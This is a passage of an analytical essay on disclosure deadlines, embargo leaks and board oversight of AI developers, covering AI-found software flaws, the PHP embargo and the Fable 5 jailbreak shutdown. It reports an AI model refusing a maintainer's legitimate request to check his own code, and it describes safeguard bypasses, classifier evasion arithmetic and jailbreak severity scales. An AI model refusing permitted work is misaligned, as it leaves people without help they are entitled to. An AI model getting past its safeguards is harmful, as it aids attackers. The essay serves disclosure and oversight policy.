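The results partly answer his doubt about Google's neutrality. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero listed six flaws from that year that were still unfixed after their deadlines. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, including two that the team had reported 231 days earlier.

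It is hard to tell whether the notices have sped up repairs. The same page lists 57 closed reports from 2026. Half took 42 days or less, and only three took more than 90. Among 37 reports from June to December 2025 for which Google Project Zero gives a repair time, about a third took more than 90 days. But the 2026 figures will worsen as the slowest repairs come in, and the mix of vendors has changed. More importantly, the trial was meant to get fixes onto people's devices sooner, and for 46 of the 57 closed reports, Project Zero doesn't know when the first user's device received the fix.

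### When repair is the bottleneck

A Project Zero researcher took less than a day to find a flaw in BigWave, a driver in Google's Pixel phones, according to Google Project Zero (2026). Google then took about 200 days to fix each of the three BigWave flaws that the team reported in June 2025. Deadlines are designed for vendors that could work faster, as Google presumably could, and they do much less for maintainers who are already working as fast as they can.

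Suppose a project receives ten valid reports a week, can fix only five, and handles them in the order they arrive. After t weeks, 5t reports are waiting, so a new one will wait t weeks. From week 13 onwards, new reports will miss a 90-day deadline. With a 30-day deadline, this starts after just over four weeks.

AI has pushed some volunteer projects in this direction. In 2025, the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, free software that handles video in Chrome, Firefox and YouTube, quarrelled with Google over a flaw that Google's AI had found in code for playing a 1995 video game. According to Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google*, they fixed the flaw, dismissed it as "slop" and told Google to fund the project or stop sending bugs. It's FOSS reported that they objected to a public 90-day deadline for a flaw that affected the first 10 to 20 frames of one old game.

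The clearest figures come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which launched in April 2026 and uses the company's models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic lists many of the findings in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of 2 November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries but marked only 15 more flaws as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

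The count of 217 makes repair look slower than it is. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date shows 629 flaws patched, about one in eight of the 5,087 it had reported, because the dashboard includes patches that don't yet have the "fixed" label in the ledger. Some of the remaining reports don't describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 Anthropic reports weren't vulnerabilities. Of the other 15, six were minor and nine awaited assessment.

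Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another Anthropic finding. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, therefore seems to misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates when it also treats them as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's findings wait.

Anthropic also has a backlog of flaws to review and report. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It has confirmed some flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. The countdown to disclosure starts when a flaw is reported, so these flaws have no deadline. In June, VulnCheck found ten flaws in the ledger that Anthropic had not disclosed by the 90-day deadline.

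Some maintainers have considered giving up embargoes for AI-found flaws. Stanley coordinates reports for large open-source projects, with embargoes of at most 90 days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), he described a system "bursting at the seams", in which handling every report privately caused accidental leaks. Making reports public on arrival would let many more people help with repairs. Dahlman replied that publishing immediately wouldn't reduce the work and would cause more interruptions, which should be reserved for real emergencies. Stanley decided to keep using embargoes for now, but only where necessary.

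The maintainers of curl have found a reasonable compromise. According to Cornelißen, since 26 October they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which leaves secrecy for flaws that could do serious damage. Finders can also do more of the repair themselves. In July 2026, Google began attaching AI-written patches to some of its automated reports. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, promise that Google engineers will review each patch during the trial phase.

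AI strengthens the case for short deadlines, because other people are likely to find the same flaw sooner, but it also lengthens the queue for repairs. In its new policy, Anthropic tries to address both problems by shortening the deadlines and promising to agree on a manageable pace with any project before sending it many reports. This protects maintainers, but the flaws Anthropic holds back stay secret for longer than the policy's 30- or 45-day deadlines suggest.

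### Separate deadlines for the notice and the full record

An AI developer can't so easily blame a backlog for delays in fixing its own systems, because its board can approve money for more engineers. The board should also be told when the backlog is long. But when the company's own staff find a flaw, no outsider sets a deadline. Outside researchers also have less freedom to disclose what they find. Anthropic asks those who find flaws in its systems not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing that they may, whereas Project Zero makes a flaw's existence public within about a week.

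An overseer needs to receive notice of a flaw by one deadline and the full record by a later one. The record would cover what the flaw allowed, who knew about it and when, what they decided, and why the repair took as long as it did.

A notice leaves out the technical detail, so the company can send it before anyone knows how to fix the flaw. Project Zero's public notices are a useful precedent, and a private notice to a director avoids most of the criticism they attracted. It can state the flaw's severity, which Schneier found lacking in the public notices. The libpng problem mostly disappears too, because outsiders can't normally read the changes to a company's private code.

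The company can normally wait until the flaw is fixed before giving the record to its overseer, because a leak before then could help an attacker. But the delay still needs a final date. Otherwise the overseer might never receive the record of a jailbreak that the company can weaken but not fully fix.

Under Project Zero's and Anthropic's policies, the vendor asks for more time and the finder decides. When an AI developer finds a flaw in its own system, management should have to ask the overseer's committee to extend the record deadline, and the committee should grant or refuse the extension as the finder would. If management could extend the deadline itself, it could postpone a record that might show how slowly it had acted.

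A director may struggle to judge whether engineers need two more weeks. She could ask an outside reviewer, but Project Zero's grace period suggests a simpler rule. The team grants 14 extra days only if the vendor commits to releasing the fix in that time, and a director can check that promise without understanding the flaw. The committee could also let an employee enforce the dates, provided that management can't overrule that employee. Project Zero's staff work for Google and still publish a list of Google's overdue flaws, although this hasn't made Google fix every flaw on time.

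Management should have almost no power to extend the notice deadline. A late repair makes the notice more urgent, and a flaw still under investigation can be reported as "severity not yet known". Delay may be justified if the notice itself could do harm, for instance if investigators suspect an intruder is reading a director's email. In that case, another overseer should receive the notice on time. A later date for overseers wouldn't postpone any report the law requires.

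A company can still meet both deadlines by starting the clock late. If the clock starts when management confirms a flaw, a slow confirmation gives the company extra time, just as Anthropic's unreported findings have no deadline yet. It would be better to start the clock when an employee first logs the suspected flaw, even though some notices will then turn out to be false alarms.

Overseers could check that date with a method Anthropic uses in its ledger. Before a maintainer hears about a flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description of the finding. Nobody can practically work back from the hash to the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether the text has changed. An AI developer could send its overseers a hash on the day its staff log a flaw and the description when the record is due. The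 overseers should rely on the day they received the hash, since the dates in Anthropic's ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. They also couldn't use this method to detect a flaw that nobody logged.

Management may also decide not to fix a flaw. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't fix something, the team publishes the details before day 90 because there is no patch to wait for. An overseer should likewise receive the record as soon as management decides this, with the technical detail removed if attackers could still use it. The committee can then decide whether to accept the risk.

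## How embargoes leak, and how AI has weakened them

A disclosure deadline only matters if the flaw stays secret until then. Most of the examples in CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* are ordinary mistakes, such as copying an email to the wrong person or saying too much at a conference. CERT/CC considers malicious leaks rare. AI agents can now build an attack from very little information, so small leaks have become more dangerous.

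### Accident, ignorance, publicity and betrayal

A public fix can reveal a flaw even if no one who was told about it in confidence leaks it. In 2026, a developer working on a Linux flaw told a closed list of security engineers how serious it was, but fixed it in public without saying what the change was for. This is common practice for Linux, whose code anyone can read. Someone else noticed the change, realised what it meant and shared it publicly, which ended the embargo.

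The PHP embargo of October 2026 broke partly because a forum user didn't know it existed. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began circulating online. Hacker News user petecooper had posted them to warn people who update PHP every four weeks that this release was urgent. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* quotes petecooper apologising and explaining that a contact had said there was no embargo. Other people were leaking too.

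The news had reached petecooper without the conditions attached to it. A chief executive who mentions a flaw to a director on the phone could easily leave out the conditions too, because a spoken warning has no label unless the speaker adds one.

Other recipients know the rules and publish early anyway. In November 2026, the security company Semgrep received advance notice of a serious flaw and prepared protections for its customers. Someone else published a blog post about the flaw roughly six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026), a veteran researcher at Semgrep, blamed a desire for clicks. He named neither the publisher nor the flaw, so outsiders can't check his account of the motive. He does accept some reasons for breaking an embargo, including active exploitation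 and a vendor deliberately concealing a dangerous flaw.

Leaks by trusted partners are harder to prove. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so they can prepare defences. In 2012, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. In July 2025, attackers began breaking into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before Microsoft released its first patches for them. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether details had leaked from the programme.

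The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one. A researcher had demonstrated the SharePoint flaws at a hacking contest that May, and attackers could also have found them independently. Microsoft nevertheless stopped giving example attack code to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members would get a general written description instead. An AI developer could likewise send less detail to an overseer it has doubts about.

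### Six hours early

After the forum leak, PHP's maintainers rescheduled the release for a day earlier, at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. At 07:41 that day, Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, published versions of PHP that contained the fix. Attackers can compare a fixed program with the old one to find the flaw, so anyone still waiting for the patch was in more danger.

PHP's maintainers publish source code, which Debian, Red Hat and others turn into software that people can install. Close to 100 vendors were working to the agreed date.

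Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of active exploitation, and that several security companies had confirmed exploitation in this case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, replied that those companies had seen only attempts. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with Adermann because someone is always probing, so an embargo that ended at the first attempt would never last.

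Lorenc's worry had some basis. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches and about three days before the forum leak. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several other companies also saw attempts before the release. But PHP's security team knew of no working exploit when it published the fix, and some of the evidence going around was false. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) recounts that Dusch, a security engineer at the foundation, checked several screenshots of supposed attacks and found that the attacks worked only on a modified copy of PHP.

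Chainguard probably made the wrong decision. It gave users of its packages a six-hour head start and left everyone else more exposed. The dispute also shows that embargo terms with an exception for active exploitation should state whether failed attempts count and who decides.

The emergency led companies and governments to take hundreds of websites offline (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Yet attackers seem to have gained little at first. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This may be partly because Cloudflare and similar companies had used the weeks before the leak to prepare their protections.

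CERT/CC advises everyone in an embargo to be ready to end it immediately and publish whatever advice they have. It doesn't recommend punishing leakers, which should make people more willing to admit honest mistakes, as petecooper did.

### How little an AI agent needs

According to Lorenc, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the flaw itself by giving a leading AI model a basic request to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details the next day.

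Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who maintains open-source software, had a similar experience that August with cohttp, a library that programs use to handle web traffic. The trading firm Jane Street had found a flaw in it with Anthropic's Claude Fable and reported it to him privately. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes how he asked his own AI tools to check the affected code for flaws of the same general type. Claude refused on security grounds. A Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, complied and found several related flaws, and his agent built a working attack on a test server in under a minute.

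He then publicly posted a proposed fix so other developers could check it. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving probes that matched the flaw. He concluded that automated watchers were reading public code changes, and that attackers could have found the flaw from a rumour well before the fix appeared.

The two observations support different conclusions. The probes came after he had published code, so they are evidence about the danger of public fixes, not of rumours. They are also weaker evidence than they look, because a probe isn't a successful attack and the timing could be a coincidence. Automated scanners send suspicious requests to web servers all the time, and we don't know how often his site normally received this kind.

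His test with his own agents is relevant to rumours because it shows that a rough description was enough in at least one case. But he is an expert on this software, had read the report, and knew which code to examine. A stranger with a vaguer hint might have spent hours on the wrong part of the library or given up. A single maintainer's experience with one library can't show how often a rumour is enough, or how much it helps an attacker who would have searched the code anyway.

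Madhavapeddy cites an older experiment that does include a comparison. Fang and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-4 a set of 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had the public description of each flaw, and only 7% when it didn't. The set was small. The model is also very old now, so today's agents would presumably do better in both conditions. And a public description contains more information than a rumour. Still, the large gap suggests that most of the difficulty lay in knowing where to look.

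He also points to an estimate that attackers now exploit flaws seven days before the patch on average, compared with about 63 days after it in 2018 and 2019. This has limited relevance to leaks, because attackers can find a flaw before the patch without any hint. His example of marimo, a programming tool, is more relevant. The first exploitation attempt came nine hours after the public advisory, although nobody had published attack code.

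Knowing where a flaw is can make it much cheaper to find. Suppose a company runs 200 internal systems, one has a serious flaw, and an AI agent can search each for $50 (all invented figures). An attacker who searches them in random order will spend about $5,000 on average, while one who knows the system's name will spend $50. A hint that leaves out the name doesn't make the search cheaper, but the attacker still learns from it that there is something to find.

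### Whether a flaw found with AI is already public

*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison's view that such fast discovery appears incompatible with existing open-source embargoes. Maintainers had been arguing about this since April. Stanley started the discussion by asking whether he should assume that other people could trivially find any flaw a researcher had found with AI.

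Jacob Bachmeyer argued that maintainers should treat flaws found with AI as publicly known, because a model will give a similar result to anyone who asks a similar question. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer, went further in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), writing that "Embargoes now play against security". He argued that users stay exposed for as long as maintainers wait, and that a determined attacker without the best model can find the same flaw more slowly by running a small one several times. Tarreau now removes unnecessary details from the public description of a fix and releases the fix.

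In the same thread, Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, listed others who seemed to agree. He linked to the Linux kernel's documentation on security bugs and a presentation on BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that translate website names into network addresses.

Red Hat still defends embargoes. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed at finding and exploiting flaws doesn't remove the need for a process run by people and based on trust. Her article came out five days after the PHP release. Red Hat sells software that it has to repackage and test after others have fixed it, so the company and its customers benefit from advance notice more than most.

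The PHP case supports both sides. Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on 11 August, and Wiz reported another way to attack it 13 days later. This fits Bachmeyer's argument well, although Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme and both were looking closely at PHP. But the flaw was hard to fix. PHP's developers had seen the first signs of it in 2024, but according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), they spent months unable to agree on a repair that wouldn't break other software. Publishing in August would have revealed the flaw to attackers before anyone could patch it.

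Bachmeyer's argument is therefore too strong. Even if anyone could find a flaw, attackers may not have found it yet. Suppose they have a steady 1-in-30 chance of finding it each day, a much faster rate than the one used earlier to illustrate standard deadlines. The chance that an attacker has found it is then 21% after a week and 95% after 90 days. At that rate, a week of secrecy would usually protect users, but three months would almost always fail. This favours shorter embargoes rather than none, except for flaws that maintainers can fix at once and less serious flaws, which curl's maintainers already handle in public.

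Tarreau's method shortens the wait, but it relies on attackers not noticing what a vaguely described fix is for. The Linux leak and perhaps the cohttp probes suggest that someone will notice. The method works best where users install updates quickly, and PHP's long chain of distributors makes that difficult.

OpenAI's five-stage plan, published on the day of the PHP release, keeps the embargo but tells more people in stages. As Zorz describes it, maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws. Next, they tell organisations that need a head start, such as a distributor adapting the fix for an older version or a security company writing a filter. They tell governments third, then a wider group of distributors and operators once the fix and the release plans are settled. After the release, everyone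 involved publishes guidance and helps people install the patch.

Under this plan, governments learn of a flaw before much of the industry does, unlike in the Meltdown and Spectre case. Maintainers decide who gets early access by considering how an organisation can protect others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. They reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, a public patch reveals it, or the repair stalls. OpenAI doesn't say how long the embargo should last. It has asked maintainers and others about that, and about how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks.

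OpenAI wrote the plan for flaws in widely used software, not for its own board.

### Board papers that could help an attacker

OpenAI warns in the plan that "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", so companies should be more careful about what they send to overseers. A component's name now often counts as technical detail. For example, a board paper might say that a flaw in the staff login system could let outsiders copy the company's AI models. The paper names the component and the effect, so an attacker's agent would know where to search and what to search for, but an engineer might think it harmless because it contains no code or instructions.

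The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) says that a public warning about a coming security release should give the release date, but never the component, the symptom or the affected versions. A notice to a director would add the severity, but it can usually leave out the component.

Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, argued that a warning would have to be nearly meaningless to be safe, and that even then people could learn something by watching how the recipients changed their behaviour. An emergency board meeting a week before a product launch, for example, might alert an observant employee or investor. This is a fair concern about secrecy in general, but a poor reason to tell directors nothing. The company can put a notice on the agenda of a regular meeting or send it only to a contact director. It should protect the notice as it does the engineers'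 reports and keep it out of ordinary email.

Faster discovery also weakens the case for making overseers wait. A leak from a director gives attackers something new only if none of them has already found the flaw. At the rate of one in 30 per day, the chance that none has is 37% on day 30 and 14% on day 60. Keeping a director uninformed therefore protects less over time, while she becomes more likely to have to deal with a real attack. This calculation somewhat understates the harm of a leak, which can tell a thousand attackers what only one knew before.

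How quickly outsiders find a flaw depends on what they can examine. Anyone with an account can search a public model for jailbreaks, so a developer that keeps one from its board for months is probably hiding it more effectively from the board than from attackers. Outsiders may need much longer to find a weakness in the company's internal systems, because that code is private. Secrecy is still valuable there, and a paper that reveals the weakness's location would be especially useful to an attacker. The company has good reason to withhold the location from its directors until it fixes the flaw, but that doesn't justify hiding that the flaw exists.

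An AI developer bound by another company's embargo may not be allowed to say even that much. Red Hat's policy, for example, typically keeps a flaw's existence private until the release date. A developer that accepts similar terms should ask at the start whether it may notify its directors.

### Putting board papers into AI services

A busy director may paste a long paper into an AI service and ask for a summary. Stanley raised a related worry about maintainers who use AI to write patches and advisories during an embargo. He thought the services would add the text to their training data, which might help other users find the flaw.

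A more immediate danger is that prompts sent to AI providers can leak. Moore (2026), chief research officer of the security company Dragos, reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the company planted traps in about two million AI prompts and discovered breaches at three providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings. Each prompt contained unique web links and working passwords or keys that nobody had an honest reason to use, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. Dragos therefore knew that anyone who used one had read the prompt.

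The study ran from July to November 2026. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three breached companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of the stolen keys within hours. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, which the same companies were processing. Resellers and a Chinese AI lab also used the planted information, often from prompts sent with a setting that is supposed to stop providers from keeping data.

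OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many AI providers, then removed three of those providers. It also stopped advertising 125 of its connections as keeping no data, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

The study is good evidence that a privacy setting doesn't guarantee secrecy, and that a provider may not know for months that someone is reading its customers' prompts. But it doesn't show that every AI service leaks. The three breached companies host models for others, and a director who uses a leading developer's own service under a business contract may face a much lower risk. The method also misses anyone who reads a prompt without touching the bait.

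A director who pastes a notice into such a service discloses it beyond the need-to-know list, to the service's operator and perhaps to a hosting company she has never heard of. An AI developer can avoid most of this exposure by giving directors a model that runs on its own protected servers, unless the notice concerns a breach of those servers. In that case, directors should read the paper themselves, which is easier if the company keeps it short.

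## Jailbreaks that have no complete fix

An embargo on a software flaw normally ends when the vendor releases a patch. Developers can make a jailbreak harder to use, but nobody has built a model that is immune to all jailbreaks. An embargo that waited for a complete fix would never end, and ending it sooner reveals a flaw that attackers may still be able to use.

### Why developers can't finish the repair

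Developers train a model on examples of requests it should refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the model learns only an approximate boundary between those requests and the rest. Better examples make the boundary more accurate but never exact. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt.

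The proof doesn't establish how hard the next jailbreak will be to find, and developers have made finding one harder. By January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a stronger method of attack. In April, it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These results come from different models and testers, so they don't measure a trend. But they suggest that a defence against jailbreaks, unlike most patches for ordinary software bugs, can weaken when someone invents a better attack, even if the developer has changed nothing.

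Repairs also have an ongoing downside for legitimate users. Much of the protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests as a "safety margin" around the harmful ones. A wider margin stops more jailbreaks but also blocks more programmers with legitimate questions. How thoroughly to fix a jailbreak is therefore partly a business decision of the kind boards are used to making.

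Disclosure is harder to time when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. A coordinator can hold the vendors of shared software to one release date because each will eventually have a patch. With a jailbreak, one company may have a filter working within days, while another waits for its next round of training and a third doesn't count jailbreaks as security flaws. An embargo that lasts until all three are ready may never end.

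### What could end the embargo instead

An embargo could end once the developer has added a protection and tests show that the known jailbreak rarely works. But even with a high blocking rate, a persistent attacker can be likely to succeed. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If the company closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5% per account. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks a prompt once will usually block it again, but attackers can vary the prompt. A useful test would therefore include close variations of the original jailbreak and count how many attempts the company allows.

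Someone who didn't build the protection should also test it. The embargo should end on a fixed date even if the jailbreak still works when tested, for the same reason that software vendors have a fixed date. If the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, the embargo should end on the same date for all of them.

The developer needn't include the prompt in what it publishes on that date. Publishing a software flaw in full helps users who still have to install the patch and researchers who want to check it. Users of an AI model have nothing to install, so they gain little from seeing the prompt. The developer could disclose the jailbreak's existence, severity and repair time, and show the rest to vetted researchers.

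Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose much the same limit on disclosure in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or a "responsible disclosure period". They don't define a fix or say how long the period should last.

### Fable 5, from release to return

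Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had extra safeguards to block dangerous uses of that skill. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government hadn't objected.

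Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

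Other reports make this sound less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. None of these accounts mentions an agreed embargo, so Amazon doesn't seem to have broken one.

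Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat it didn't explain. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

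The administration blamed Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials described the controls to Politico as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

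According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling a model for such a reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to everyone.

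The two sides agreed on most of the events but not on how much a narrow jailbreak matters. The government may also have had reasons for acting besides the jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though the evidence was unclear and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

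Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. She told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than the report justified. The Decoder reports that she didn't consider Amazon's finding a jailbreak at all. Her opinion deserves more weight than most because she had read the report. But Anthropic chose her, and there is no sign that Amazon or the government chose a second reader.

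Anthropic's 12 June description of the report mentioned a demonstration that had identified a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, so the addition doesn't undermine its argument. Still, a director who relied on the first description wouldn't have known about the exploit code, which was the part most likely to alarm a government.

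Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse two days later. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Anthropic ended the dispute with a more modest measure, training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back online the next day.

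The government thus accepted a partial repair and an outside test, which is also a sensible way to end an embargo. The repair took less than three weeks. This gives some support to the administration's complaint that Anthropic could have done more at the start, but it does not support a 90-minute deadline.

No public record shows when Anthropic told its board or the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust about Amazon's report. Neither the company's two statements nor the accounts in Fortune and Axios mention either body. The directors and trustees may still have been told, and they almost certainly knew about the shutdown. But the directors may not have known about the jailbreak during the short period between Amazon's warning and the government's demand, though Amazon's chief executive did. A notice would have been most useful then, because the board could have decided for itself whether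 to pause the model.

### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to compare their views of the jailbreak's severity. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

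A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-quality output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
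| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The sum of the four scores sets the starting level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the developer may raise the level but may not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous on its own, a combination with other open flaws, and a lack of near-term protection. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour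 for many kinds of attack.

Because discoverability is one of the axes, a leak can make a jailbreak more severe without any change to the model. Suppose a jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponization. The finder has told only the developer, so it scores 0 for discoverability and 7 in total. Then someone posts it online. If the top score for discoverability is 4, the total rises to 11. If "high" starts at 9 points, the leak has moved the jailbreak from CJS-2 to CJS-3. (The scores and the cut-off are invented.)

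A jailbreak reported to a director as "medium" may be one that would become "high" if a single misdirected email revealed the method. The company should give her both the current severity level and the level that would apply if the method became public. She could also see from the gap between them how much protection the embargo provides.

The rule against lowering a level is weaker than it looks, because the developer also chooses the four scores. Capability gain matters most, since a zero there overrides the other scores. Amazon's method would probably have scored at or near zero on capability gain, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. The scale Anthropic drafted would therefore have settled the June dispute largely in Anthropic's favour.

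The idea behind the axis is reasonable, though. Anthropic illustrates it with the Log4j flaw of 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have given attackers something very valuable, but today every scanner detects the flaw. CNAS, which has no stake in Anthropic's model, also proposes rating a jailbreak as less severe if it unlocks only what people can already get elsewhere. But each new release of a powerful model adds to what people can get elsewhere, so jailbreaks could score lower every year while the harm that attackers can do with them grows.

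CNAS's list of axes, unlike Anthropic's, includes whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also through a long conversation or a long stretch of autonomous work. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is a much smaller problem than the same jailbreak of a model that can operate a company's live systems. The newsletter also argues that people will doubt a scale maintained by the companies it applies to. Its author prefers an independent body and suggests OWASP, a security organisation whose rival scoring project he helped found.

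In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Such a scale would be less tied to one company, but the forum's members are still developers rating their own models.

### Where a finder can take a jailbreak

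Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 96 (36%). Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them and eight ruled them out. By contrast, all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data through AI systems accepted those reports.

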